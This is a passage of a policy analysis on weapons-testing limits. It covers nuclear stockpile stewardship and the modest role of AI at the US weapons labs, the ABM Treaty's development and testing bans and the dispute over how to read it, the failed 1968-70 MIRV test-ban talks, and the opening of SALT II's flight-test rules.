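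Simulation can also delay the need for tests that remain legal. The W87-1 warhead is meant for the new Sentinel missile, and problems with the missile have delayed its flight tests. Budil wrote that the laboratories had kept the warhead on schedule by combining simulations with ground experiments and other flights, which put off the need for full-scale flight tests by several years. A cap on flight tests might therefore constrain a programme later than it once would have, after engineers had settled more of the design.

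### The unequal inheritance of test data

The country that tested most has the most to check its simulations against. Prager and Córdova Carrizales give these totals:

| State | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 |
| Russia, including Soviet tests | 715 |
| France | 210 |
| Britain | 45 |
| China | 45 |

Mason counts 1,054 American tests, probably because he includes 24 held jointly with Britain. By the lower count, the United States conducted about 23 tests for every Chinese test, and Russia conducted about 16.

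These ratios somewhat exaggerate the practical gap. Many early American and Soviet tests involved designs that nobody would build now, and scientists learn less from a second test of a design than from the first. But a longer record also gives them more failures and odd results to check their simulations against. With 45 tests, Chinese scientists have far fewer chances to discover that their models are wrong. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Brumfiel that China could gain much more technically from new tests than the United States or Russia.

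### What AI has changed so far

The weapons laboratories now use AI in several ways, but most of the demonstrated uses are some distance from the physics of a warhead.

| Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Searching old weapons documents | Working at Los Alamos, with more than two million documents |
| Chatbots for analysis and paperwork | Working at Sandia since 2024 |
| Designing a flight-test vehicle | Demonstrated with Aires Tide |
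| Converting old records into data that AI can use | Proposed |
| Optimising complex weapon subsystems | Expected as the technology matures |
| Improving warhead designs | A stated aim of the Genesis Mission |

The Los Alamos search tool, Terrier, is probably the most relevant to stewardship. It uses language models to summarise and index the laboratory's eight decades of records, then answers questions with passages from the documents. Its manager, Tiffany Clendenin, said that cataloguing the records would have taken people about 2,000 years. Terrier helps scientists find old test results, but this does not show that they need fewer tests.

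The other examples do not show that AI has reduced the need for tests either. The United States had already gone three decades without nuclear explosions before these tools arrived. To show that AI made a difference, the laboratories would have to certify a warhead that their earlier methods could not have supported, and they have not publicly claimed to have done so. David Beck, who runs NNSA's weapons programmes, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that stewardship tools allow "development of the future stockpile" without underground tests, but he was describing the programme as a whole.

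AI seems more likely to widen the gap between countries with more and less test data than to narrow it, at least for certification. Williams, the head of NNSA, wrote in War on the Rocks that the Genesis Mission would draw on the government's "unique classified datasets". Other countries can buy or build similar models, but they can't train them on American test data. The United States can't yet fully use this advantage, because much of the old data is not yet digitised or organised in a way that suits AI, as Laura McGill, the director of Sandia, wrote in Roberts's collection.

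A state that has conducted few nuclear tests could use AI to make up for a shortage of skilled engineers, or to learn more from published physics and its own experiments. China is building a laser fusion facility with an experimental bay about 50 percent larger than Livermore's, which may give it more experimental data. But a model trained on simulations will reproduce their errors, and one trained on tested designs will be least reliable for designs unlike them. AI can therefore suggest thousands of candidate warheads without showing which would work.

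AI could make the test ban harder to sustain. If it makes old test data more valuable, states with little of that data will have a stronger reason to want new tests.

### Does stewardship defeat the test ban?

Prager, a physicist at Princeton, and Córdova Carrizales, a doctoral student at MIT, argue that stewardship violates the spirit of the 1996 treaty, which they say was meant to slow the improvement and spread of nuclear weapons by limiting what states learn from explosions. They argue that the United States now learns more from its experiments and computers than it did from tests, so it gets the benefits of testing while everyone else accepts the ban. They note that research and technology funding for the programme rose from $2 billion in 2019 to a requested $4.2 billion for fiscal 2026.

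They also say the programme's purpose has changed. According to its 1994 strategy, the United States was designing no new weapons but hoped for breakthroughs that might support new designs later. Since 2018, official plans have put more emphasis on new capabilities. Other countries may respond by building up their own programmes, as JASON warned in 1994, and a design that is unusual enough might lead its makers to demand a test. Prager and Córdova Carrizales would prefer a much smaller programme that keeps warheads safe and secure but accepts slightly less certainty about their yield. They doubt that any enemy would gamble on American warheads failing.

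This is a weak legal claim because the treaty's negotiators did not restrict design or simulation, but it is a largely fair description of the programme, and the laboratories hardly dispute it. According to the summary of Roberts's collection, stewardship "has given way to stockpile transformation".

Defenders of stewardship have a better argument about what would happen without it. Miller thinks that the programme gives presidents enough confidence to forgo explosive tests, and that resuming them would do American interests more harm than good. He was answering Schneider's call for tests, months before Prager and Córdova Carrizales published their article, but his reasoning applies to both. Doubts about whether stewardship would work contributed to the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999. A president with a much weaker programme would probably hear more calls for a test, particularly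 if a fault appeared in a deployed warhead. Prager and Córdova Carrizales accept that stewardship made it easier for the United States to agree to the ban, and that resuming tests would probably be worse than the present arrangement.

Their argument about new designs is stronger. A programme could maintain old warheads without developing new ones, and a government could promise to do so. Other states would struggle to verify that promise, because maintenance and design use the same computers and many of the same experiments.

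## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and its ban on developing and testing new defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, covered systems for shooting down strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles that would carry nuclear warheads from one country to the other. The nuclear test bans did not restrict design work, but the ABM Treaty banned development as well as testing and deployment for several kinds of missile defence. The treaty lasted thirty years, and for more than half of that time politicians and lawyers argued over where forbidden development began.

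The two governments limited defences because they expected defences to provoke a missile build-up. Many analysts and officials thought neither country would cap its missiles while the other built widespread defences against them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000). The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty prevented a race in anti-missile systems but reduced competition in offensive weapons only marginally, if at all.

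### What the treaty allowed

The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that the treaty let each country defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have up to 100 interceptors on 100 fixed launchers, within a radius of 150 kilometres. A protocol in 1974 cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Congress voted to shut that site almost as soon as it was fully operational, and the army took it out of service in February 1976.

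The treaty allowed each country to continue developing and testing fixed, land-based defences at agreed ranges, with no more than 15 test launchers. The American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one was at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan.

The treaty was much stricter about other kinds of defence. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and the parties agreed that it ruled out interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

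Article V was mainly meant to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves or breaks an agreement and fields the forbidden weapon before others can respond. Fixed sites with large radars take years to build, and satellites can photograph the construction. Mobile launchers need little site preparation, so a state that had already tested them could have spread them across its territory soon after they left the factory. The test ban was supposed to keep each country several years from a nationwide defence. Each country also promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that the other used to check compliance, or to hide anything from them.

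### Where development began

The treaty doesn't define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began with field tests of a prototype or a "breadboard" model, a rough assembly of parts built to see whether a device works. Laboratory work before that point was legal. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this reading, but the two governments never adopted it as a formal definition.

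The negotiators set the limit at outdoor component tests because that was about the earliest stage at which they could hope to detect a violation. Satellites and radars had a fair chance of noticing a prototype at a test range or in orbit. The limit applied earlier than a ban on full-system tests would have, but it left research and design unrestricted. An engineer could legally design a space-based interceptor in complete detail, provided nobody tested a working model outdoors.

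Even supporters of missile defences accepted something close to this line. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued for a loose reading of the treaty, but still said that "development begins when testing begins".

Deciding which devices the ban covered was much harder. The ban applied to ABM systems and their components, meaning interceptors, launchers, radars and anything capable of substituting for them. A device that only assisted a component counted as an "adjunct" and was legal. The legality of a test could therefore depend on whether the equipment worked well enough to replace a component, which outsiders could rarely judge. The rule also gave officials a reason to emphasise their own equipment's limits.

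Article VI banned giving weapons built for other purposes the ability to counter strategic missiles, and banned testing them "in an ABM mode". Without these bans, a state might have quietly upgraded thousands of anti-aircraft missiles, which can resemble anti-missile interceptors. In 1978 the two governments clarified that testing "in an ABM mode" meant trying to intercept a target that flew like a strategic missile. This testing rule was easier to verify than the rule on components, because a radar can follow a target's path much more easily than an analyst can judge what an interceptor could do.

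The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they would be of little use for guiding a nationwide defence. In 1983 the United States announced that it had detected a large Soviet radar under construction far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty. The monitoring worked, since the United States found the radar before it was finished, but the two governments took six years to settle the dispute.

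The negotiators also knew that lasers or other new devices might replace interceptors and radars. In a supplement called Agreed Statement D, the parties said that if anyone created ABM systems "based on other physical principles", they would have to discuss and agree specific limits on them. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* summarises the result as a ban on futuristic defences such as lasers, except for research and development on land-based ones.

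### The broad and narrow readings

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored several technologies, including space-based lasers, whose testing Article V seemed to forbid.

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", as Harbour recounts in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989). This surprised the secretary of state, George Shultz, among others, and dismayed Congress and the NATO allies. Eight days later Shultz announced that the new reading was "fully justified" but that SDI would keep to the old one.

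Under both the narrow and broad readings of the treaty, nobody could deploy exotic defences without a further agreement, and laboratory research was unrestricted. The readings differed on field tests of exotic defences that were mobile or based in space. Article V banned these tests under the narrow reading, but under the broad reading it covered only the technology of 1972, and Agreed Statement D was the only rule for anything newer.

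The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, made the case for the broad reading. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer argued that this list was part of the definition, so a laser was not an ABM system under Article V. The Heritage Foundation added that the negotiators had discussed possible limits on advanced technologies, and so must have expected countries to develop them.

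Harbour replied that the comma before "currently consisting of" makes the list after it a description of the systems that existed in 1972, and that "currently" would be pointless if no other kind were possible. Agreed Statement D also refers to future devices as "ABM systems", which would make no sense if the term covered only old technology.

The narrow reading is much better supported. A State Department letter from 1972, thirteen years before the dispute began, says that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function". One passage in the letter, on future systems, gives the broad reading some support because it discusses deployment without mentioning testing. But the letter's account of Article V makes no exception for new technologies.

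Sofaer also claimed that the Soviet negotiators had never accepted the narrow reading, and that the treaty therefore bound the two countries less tightly than senators had thought when they approved it. Senator Sam Nunn, who studied the record for the Senate, disputed this in 1987. He had already warned Reagan that changing the official reading would cause "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Of the treaty's American negotiators, only Paul Nitze supported the broad reading.

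Congress settled the matter in practice at the end of 1987 by funding only those SDI tests that complied with the narrow reading. The next year, when the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition to prevent a president from later reinterpreting that treaty in the same way.

Legislatures rarely enforce limits on their own country's weapons tests. Soviet officials said publicly that they accepted the narrow reading of the treaty, but the Soviet Union had no independent parliament that could have cut off the funds if the government had changed its mind.

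### Experiments designed around the rules

The programme's managers wanted impressive demonstrations, but the treaty forbade space-based tests of anything with real ABM capability. They tried to satisfy both demands, with some fairly strange results.

In September 1986 a rocket carried two satellites into orbit for an experiment called Delta 180. One satellite then attacked the other, which was firing its engine to imitate a rising Soviet missile. The experiment looked very much like a forbidden test, but it stayed just within the treaty's rules because of the interceptor's limits. The interceptor travelled at no more than about three kilometres per second, while planners wanted five to ten for a real weapon, and it could find its target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector. The Soviet Union reportedly still complained. Another state could have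 observed the collision, but it would have had trouble confirming that the interceptor's sensors were as poor as the Americans claimed.

The treaty more clearly influenced the plans for Brilliant Pebbles, a design for small interceptors that would wait in orbit and ram enemy missiles. Because the treaty banned space-based tests, the Defense Department planned to launch the interceptors from Kwajalein on ground-based rockets, so they would pass through space and fall back without entering orbit. Officials accepted that field tests of a complete prototype would still be illegal, so they also planned to test the interceptor without its main engine. It would drop onto its target and steer with small thrusters.

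These tests would have given engineers most of the information they needed for the orbital version, so the ban on space-based testing changed the form of the experiments more than it limited what engineers could learn. After a series like this, a state might have needed only a few tests in orbit before fielding the weapon, so the workaround would have removed much of the warning time that Article V was meant to provide.

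Brent Scowcroft, who later became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, proposed a simpler standard in 1988: "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?" Delta 180 would probably have failed this standard. The standard is useful because it depends on what a rival can see rather than on technical excuses that only the testing state can check.

### How much the treaty cost SDI

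Supporters of SDI thought the narrow reading seriously damaged the programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that important projects needed long planning, which could not start until the government adopted the broad reading. Under the narrow reading, the programme had consisted mainly of conceptual designs and laboratory tests, plus some work on fixed defences that it could test outdoors. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, an entry in the Congressional Record of May 1987, went further, claiming that the narrow reading would reduce SDI to an "endless, wasteful research program" and eventually end it. A Defense Science Board panel said in 1988 that nothing was more damaging to SDI than the argument over the two readings.

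Others thought the treaty would do little to hinder SDI. The physicist Ashton Carter, who did a classified study of the testing plans for the Reagan administration, concluded that SDI could answer all the known questions of scientific feasibility within the narrow reading of the treaty. Scowcroft thought the treaty would not seriously hamper a sensible programme for another decade.

Carter and Scowcroft seem closer to the truth, at least for the 1980s. SDI's first weapons were meant to be space-based rockets, and Harbour notes that both sides agreed the treaty banned those under either reading. The broad reading would mainly have freed lasers and particle beams, which were far from ready for full-scale tests. The restrictions also didn't leave the programme short of money, since it had spent about $20 billion by 1990.

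The treaty's limits affected at least one older project. While the treaty was being negotiated, American engineers were working on infrared-guided interceptors small enough for one rocket to carry several. The project's manager later told Congress that he had cancelled the multiple-warhead part because the treaty prohibited it. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a rule stopped development. However, the work was still at the stage of indoor sensor tests, which satellites could not have seen, so the rule worked because the United States chose to obey it.

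### The 1997 line between permitted and forbidden tests

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American Patriot air-defence missiles had limited success against them. The treaty permitted defences against short-range missiles but didn't define where short range ended. A highly effective defence against regional missiles might also stop some strategic ones, in which case Article VI would forbid it.

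Some Americans wanted to loosen or replace the treaty. Spring (1991), in *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles*, believed that the two governments were close to an agreement to permit effective defences. In 1995 a Senate committee tried to define in American law which defences the treaty covered. Senator Glenn, in *Analysis of 1995 Missile Defense Proposals in the Senate*, objected that a definition set by one country would bypass the treaty's amendment process.

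The United States and Russia signed a negotiated line in September 1997. It divided regional defences into two groups by the speed of their interceptors:

| Interceptor speed | Limit on test targets | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | No faster than 5 km per second and no longer in range than 3,500 km | The system is legal if it respects the limit on targets |
| Above 3 km per second | The same | No basing in space; each country decides for itself whether the system complies with the treaty |

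The limits on targets let the negotiators restrict a weapon's abilities without having to agree on what those abilities were. These limits make sense because a ballistic missile has to fly faster to go farther. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches roughly 5 kilometres per second, while an intercontinental missile reaches about 7, and radars can measure these speeds from a distance.

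The weakness of capping target speed at 5 kilometres per second is that an interceptor can still work against faster targets. It probably becomes less reliable, but engineers with good simulations can estimate by how much. Better simulation therefore makes the cap less protective, since a state can use permitted tests to predict more about the results of forbidden ones. A cautious commander might still hesitate to rely on that estimate against a nuclear attack.

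The agreements did not settle whether the treaty allowed the fastest regional defences. The Clinton administration said that the agreements would not harm any of its programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress still expected the United States to hold back its own systems to avoid long arguments with Russia about compliance. The Senate never approved the agreements, and they never took effect.

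### Withdrawal and what followed

By 2000 the American government wanted a limited defence of the whole country, which Article I prohibited. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could put 100 interceptors in Alaska. Russia wanted to keep the treaty as it was.

President George W. Bush's officials complained more about tests. On 30 July 2001 a Pentagon review group reported that its plans to test ground-based and ship-based interceptors and airborne lasers could violate the treaty. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists three possible breaches that the Pentagon identified:

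- starting construction of a test site in Alaska;
- using a ship's radar to track long-range targets;
- using ABM and non-ABM radars together in a test of a short-range interceptor.

The Pentagon promised to postpone or change a test if the two governments couldn't agree on amendments. These restrictions mattered, especially the ones on radars, because a modern defence depends on combining data from many sensors. But the list was fairly short. The head of the missile defence programme had told Congress in June that all its tests so far had complied, and the United States was already testing a ground-based system against long-range missiles.

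Bush announced the American withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect six months later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The United States could now develop and test everything that Article V had forbidden, and the results give some idea of how much the ban had restricted missile defence.

| Kind of defence | Under the treaty | After 2002 |
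|---|---|---|
| Fixed interceptors on land | Legal at test ranges and one deployment area | In service from 2004; 44 in Alaska and California by 2017 |
| Interceptors on ships | No development, testing or deployment against strategic missiles | A destroyer shot down an intercontinental-range target in November 2020 |
| Lasers on aircraft | The same | A laser on a Boeing 747 destroyed a short-range missile in 2010; the Pentagon later ended the programme |
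| Several warheads on one interceptor | Banned | The Pentagon revived the idea, then cancelled it in 2009 |
| Interceptors in space | No development, testing or deployment | None in orbit by January 2025 |

The treaty's limits on deployment probably mattered more than its limits on tests. The 44 land-based interceptors are fewer than the 100 that each country could have kept at a single permitted site, but the treaty would have forbidden their locations and their purpose of defending the whole country. It had never stopped engineers from testing such interceptors. The United States also closed Grand Forks, a defence that the treaty allowed, because the site offered too little protection for its cost.

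The ban on tests may have delayed ship-based defences more. Until 2002, the United States could not legally test them against strategic missiles. But the interceptor that succeeded in 2020 was a later design, which the Navy would have needed years to develop even without the treaty. The airborne laser and the multiple-warhead interceptor both failed to reach service for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

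This record omits any programmes that nobody proposed because the treaty made them look pointless. The effects of banning deployment and banning tests are also hard to separate, because a deployment ban discourages governments from funding development and a test ban makes deployment look further away. Little is known about the Soviet programmes that the treaty might have discouraged.

Space-based interceptors are the best comparison, because Article V banned them completely and the United States had wanted them since the 1980s. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include them. By then the United States had been free to test and field such interceptors for more than 22 years.

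Physics and cost explain this delay better than the treaty does. Golden Dome's space-based interceptors would attack missiles in the few minutes after launch when their engines are still burning. An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any given moment nearly all of them would be too far away, and a defender has to buy a great many for each one within reach of a launch. Rocket launches have become much cheaper since the 1980s, which reduces the expense but not the number of interceptors required.

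If the ABM Treaty were still in force, the United States could freely design and simulate these interceptors, but it could not legally test a prototype in orbit. Its engineers would probably go back to launching incomplete interceptors from Kwajalein.

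## The multiple-warhead missile test ban that was not agreed, 1968 to 1970

American engineers developed multiple-warhead missiles partly to overwhelm missile defences of the kind that the ABM Treaty later limited. From 1968 to 1970, officials in Washington argued over whether to propose a ban on testing these missiles while the Air Force and Navy continued to test them. By the time the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged their first proposals, in April 1970, the American tests were nearly complete. The first missiles entered service two months later, and the two countries never agreed on a test ban.

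### What the new missiles could do

Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, are warheads that share one missile but fly to separate targets. The missile's last stage, called the bus, changes course several times above the atmosphere and releases a warhead after each change. An older arrangement, the MRV, drops several warheads around a single target.

President Johnson authorised the American multiple-warhead (MIRV) programme in January 1965 (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Enough warheads could overwhelm any Soviet missile defence, and MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles, but with MIRVs it could double or triple its warheads without digging new silos.

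Critics worried about the exchange ratio, the number of enemy missiles that an attacker can destroy with each missile it fires. Suppose a missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo in case one fails, so that one missile can attack five silos. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target (an invented figure) and failures are independent, each pair has a 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96 percent chance. One missile would then destroy 4.8 silos on average. If each silo also holds a ten-warhead missile, the attacker would use ten warheads to destroy an average of 48.

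With single-warhead missiles, the same attack uses two missiles for every silo, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. With MIRVs, the attacker can destroy more missiles than it uses, so in a crisis both governments would have a reason to fire before they lost their missiles. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American land-based missile.

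In *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (1977), William Potter thought this argument was overstated because it ignored missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not easily find. By 1969 submarines carried nearly 30 percent of American launchers but less than 15 percent of Soviet ones, so the Soviet Union had better grounds for fear than the United States. Potter also suggested that MIRVs on submarines made deterrence more stable, since more warheads would survive an attack. But he accepted that if leaders feared MIRVs, that fear alone could make a crisis more dangerous.

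### The tests outran the talks

| Date | Weapon programmes | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | American MIRVs in development | Johnson proposes arms talks to Moscow |
| 16 August 1968 | First American MIRV flight test | Talks expected that autumn |
| June 1969 | Seven Minuteman missile tests complete; 21 more planned within a year | Nixon's officials debate a freeze |
| November–December 1969 | Tests continue | Exploratory talks in Helsinki; neither side raises MIRVs |
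| April 1970 | Tests near completion | US Senate calls for a halt to deployment; both sides make opening proposals in Vienna |
| June 1970 | First American MIRVs enter service; tests finish that summer | Talks continue in Vienna |
| May 1972 | American deployment continues | First strategic arms agreements, with no limit on MIRVs |
| Summer 1973 | First Soviet MIRV tests | Talks on a second agreement |
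| 1974 | First Soviet MIRVs enter service | Outline deal allows each side 1,320 missiles with MIRVs |

Kieninger dates the first American deployment of multiple-warhead missiles to 1971 or 1972, but Potter, writing much closer to the events, dates it to mid-1970.

In the summer of 1968, an assistant secretary used the Department of Defense memo *MIRV Testing* to urge his superior to postpone full flight tests from August until the end of the year. He warned that once the tests had taken place, a ban would need "very intrusive" inspections on the other side's territory. The delay would have cost the Air Force $5–10 million and the Navy nothing. A research official objected that the United States could negotiate from a stronger position after the tests, and the tests began on schedule.

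The delay would have kept a ban possible for a few more months, but it wouldn't have slowed the weapon, because the services planned to continue partial tests and field the missiles on the original date.

Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who worked on the talks, later argued that President Johnson and his secretary of state were prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defences. But days after the first MIRV test, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks planned for that autumn didn't take place.

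President Nixon, who took office in January 1969, wanted multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). In April Senator Edward Brooke urged him to propose a joint halt to testing them. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, then suggested a broad freeze called "Stop Where We Are". Nixon would not let Smith present it to the Soviets, and he forbade the delegation in Helsinki to raise MIRVs. The Soviet delegates didn't raise them either, perhaps because they expected the Americans to.

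Some supporters of a ban were willing to wait. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Ronald Spiers (1970) told his State Department superiors in March that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security. But he thought a decision could wait until after the Vienna talks opened, and that the delegation should meanwhile seek a limited agreement on numbers. The first multiple-warhead missiles were then three months from entering service. In April the Senate voted 72 to 6 for an immediate halt to the deployment of strategic weapons, but its resolution could not bind Nixon.

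### Why a ban had to stop the tests

A flight test is the last stage at which another country can see from a distance how many warheads a missile carries. Radars, satellites and ships near the impact area can follow the warheads after the bus releases them. Ted Greenwood, an analyst whom Potter quotes, judged that American sensors could detect every long-range missile fired from Soviet test sites.

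A missile in its silo can look the same from outside whether it has one warhead or several. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told the Senate in 1970 that inspectors would need to look inside the nose cone or X-ray it at close range. They would also have to arrive at short notice, before the other side could swap the contents. He doubted either country would accept this.

Observers monitoring tests might mistake a MIRV flight for an MRV test if the missile released its warheads close together. Potter preferred to ban tests of both. Otherwise, he suggested, each country could announce its tests in advance and keep to agreed flight paths, so that the other could try to photograph the release. American intelligence concluded in July 1968 that it could detect MIRV tests, but according to the Department of Defense memo, many people in the Pentagon doubted it.

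A test ban can do much less once a country has completed a successful test programme. That country keeps its data and can build the missile without further flights, and outsiders cannot check whether it has fielded any. The ban then mainly restrains the country that has not started testing.

Officials disagreed about when it would be too late for a ban. The 1968 memo implied that the first full tests would end the chance of one, but Smith was still pursuing a ban after the first missiles entered service. The chance probably faded gradually. In June 1969, with seven Minuteman tests complete, a halt would have cut the American programme short, but by the following summer it would have stopped little.

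### Two offers that could not meet

In March 1970 Nixon ordered four possible negotiating positions, which his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger (1970), set out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. Only one of them included a MIRV ban. The delegation did offer a ban in Vienna, and the Soviet Union replied with its own:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Ban | No limit |
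| Production | No limit | Ban |
| Deployment | Ban | Ban |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

Records from opposing camps support this account. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American text defending that year's agreements, the United States tried to limit testing and deployment, while the Soviet Union tried to limit production and deployment without inspection. The notes omit the American position on production, but in GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff, 1986* (1986), recorded for a television history of the nuclear age, Garthoff said that the American proposal left the United States free to manufacture MIRVs.

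The American offer would have let the United States legally stockpile thousands of MIRVs, ready to put on its missiles if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union could not even have tested one, and would have had to admit inspectors to its missile bases.

The Soviet offer would have banned producing and deploying MIRVs but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up while the United States gave up a deployment that was about to begin. Production and deployment were also the hardest stages to verify. American satellites could not have seen whether Soviet factories were making MIRVs, and without inspectors nobody could have checked whether missiles in their silos carried them.

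An obvious compromise was to ban testing, production and deployment, and to rely on monitoring for tests. On 20 May Smith asked Washington for more freedom to explore changes to the American position, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Garthoff told GBH that the delegation asked to add a production ban and keep the rest of the offer, and that Washington refused.

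Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress and to ensure that Moscow would reject it. The refusal to add a production ban is good evidence of this. The demand for inspectors is more ambiguous. At a meeting in June 1969, Nixon said that negotiators should get something in return if they gave up on-site inspection, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. This suggests that he saw the demand more as a bargaining chip than as a way to wreck the talks, though it could have served as both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had also been demanding inspection since Johnson's presidency.

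It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. Senior Soviet officials later told Garthoff they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though the United States had tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. This is second-hand testimony about a decision Soviet leaders never faced. Kieninger thinks a ban on flight tests alone became unacceptable to Moscow once the Americans had finished testing. Kissinger doubted the Soviet leaders were ready for a ban, but did not let the delegation find out whether they were.

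The first agreement, in 1972, capped missile launchers but not warheads. By the following spring Kissinger was worried about Soviet MIRVs, and he listed several possible limits in a memorandum to Nixon (Kissinger, 1973). One would have left the United States with MIRVs on its land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev rejected a freeze of this kind in May, and Soviet flight tests began that summer. In August Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

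### Was the lost chance a myth?

Potter called it a myth that the time for a verifiable MIRV ban had passed. In his view, test limits could still work after deployment, because armed forces keep firing missiles to check that ageing ones remain reliable. If the United States and the Soviet Union banned these test flights for land-based missiles with MIRVs, he argued, commanders would lose confidence in the missiles and press for replacements they could test.

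The Air Force gave him some support when it told Congress that it had averaged 43 launches a year since 1961 across its long-range missile force, and that a cut to between five and ten would seriously harm its ability to find defects. One technical expert told Potter that engineers might need 40 to 50 tests to recover the accuracy lost during a long halt. If that was right, a state that broke the ban could not quickly regain the lost accuracy.

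But Potter's plan would have worked slowly, and commanders might have kept their missiles because even a less accurate missile can destroy a city. The Air Force also hinted that it might make up for doubtful missiles by deploying more of them, though Potter expected Congress to object. So an opportunity was lost in 1968, when a ban could have prevented the force that Potter's plan might only have worn down over several years. SALT II, a later treaty, counted every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them, which avoided the need to look inside silos.

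### When the talks are slower than the tests

The United States deployed MIRVs about 22 months after their first test flight. The strategic arms talks lasted 30 months, from their opening in Helsinki to the agreements of May 1972. If the talks had begun on the day of the first test and taken just as long, they would have ended about eight months after deployment.

Slow diplomacy only partly explains the failure. Governments can move quickly when they want an agreement, as when delegations drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks. Nixon wanted MIRVs, so faster talks would probably not have produced a ban while he was president. Time mattered more under Johnson, who seems to have been willing to consider a ban but lost his opportunity to negotiate.

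Faster design would give opponents of a weapon less time to organise before its first test. About 43 months passed between Johnson's authorisation of MIRVs and their first flight, and opponents needed much of that time to organise. Potter notes that secrecy kept most arms control experts from knowing about the programme before 1964. Greenwood found that almost everyone still considered MIRVs beneficial in 1965. In January 1967, State Department experts proposed a general ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs.

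If engineers had reached a first flight in five months, the time Sandia gives for developing Aires Tide, tests would have begun in June 1965, 19 months before that proposal. Another 22 months of testing would have put MIRVs in service by April 1967, more than two years before the Helsinki talks opened. This comparison is generous about how much AI could speed up development, since Aires Tide carries instruments and a MIRV system is a far more complicated weapon. But it also assumes that flight tests would take as long as they did then, and cheaper test vehicles could shorten those too.

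If development takes months, negotiations that begin with the first test will usually be too late. Governments could instead pause testing while they negotiate, as Brooke suggested. The Joint Chiefs objected that a pause meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty. A pause can also favour whichever country has already tested more.

The other possibility is to agree on limits before anyone has a particular weapon ready, as the State Department experts proposed in 1967. A ban on testing anything "new" would lead to arguments about what counts as new. The 1968 Pentagon memo used a more practical kind of definition, which counted a flight as a full MIRV test if the missile left its original path once and released more than one warhead, or left that path more than once. Other states could check such a rule by watching the flight, without knowing the missile's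 design.

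## Missile flight-test limits in SALT II, the INF Treaty and START

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to ban MIRV tests, but in later treaties they used a missile's flight-test record to decide whether it was new and how many warheads it counted as carrying. SALT II, which President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, relied on this method most heavily. The treaty never entered into force, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, but both governments said they would observe it.

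### One new missile each

SALT II capped the number of missile launchers and bombers, and also limited new designs. Under Article IV, neither country could flight-test or deploy a new type of intercontinental missile (one with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres). Each country had one exception, a new "light" missile that could weigh no more, and lift no more, than the Soviet SS-19.

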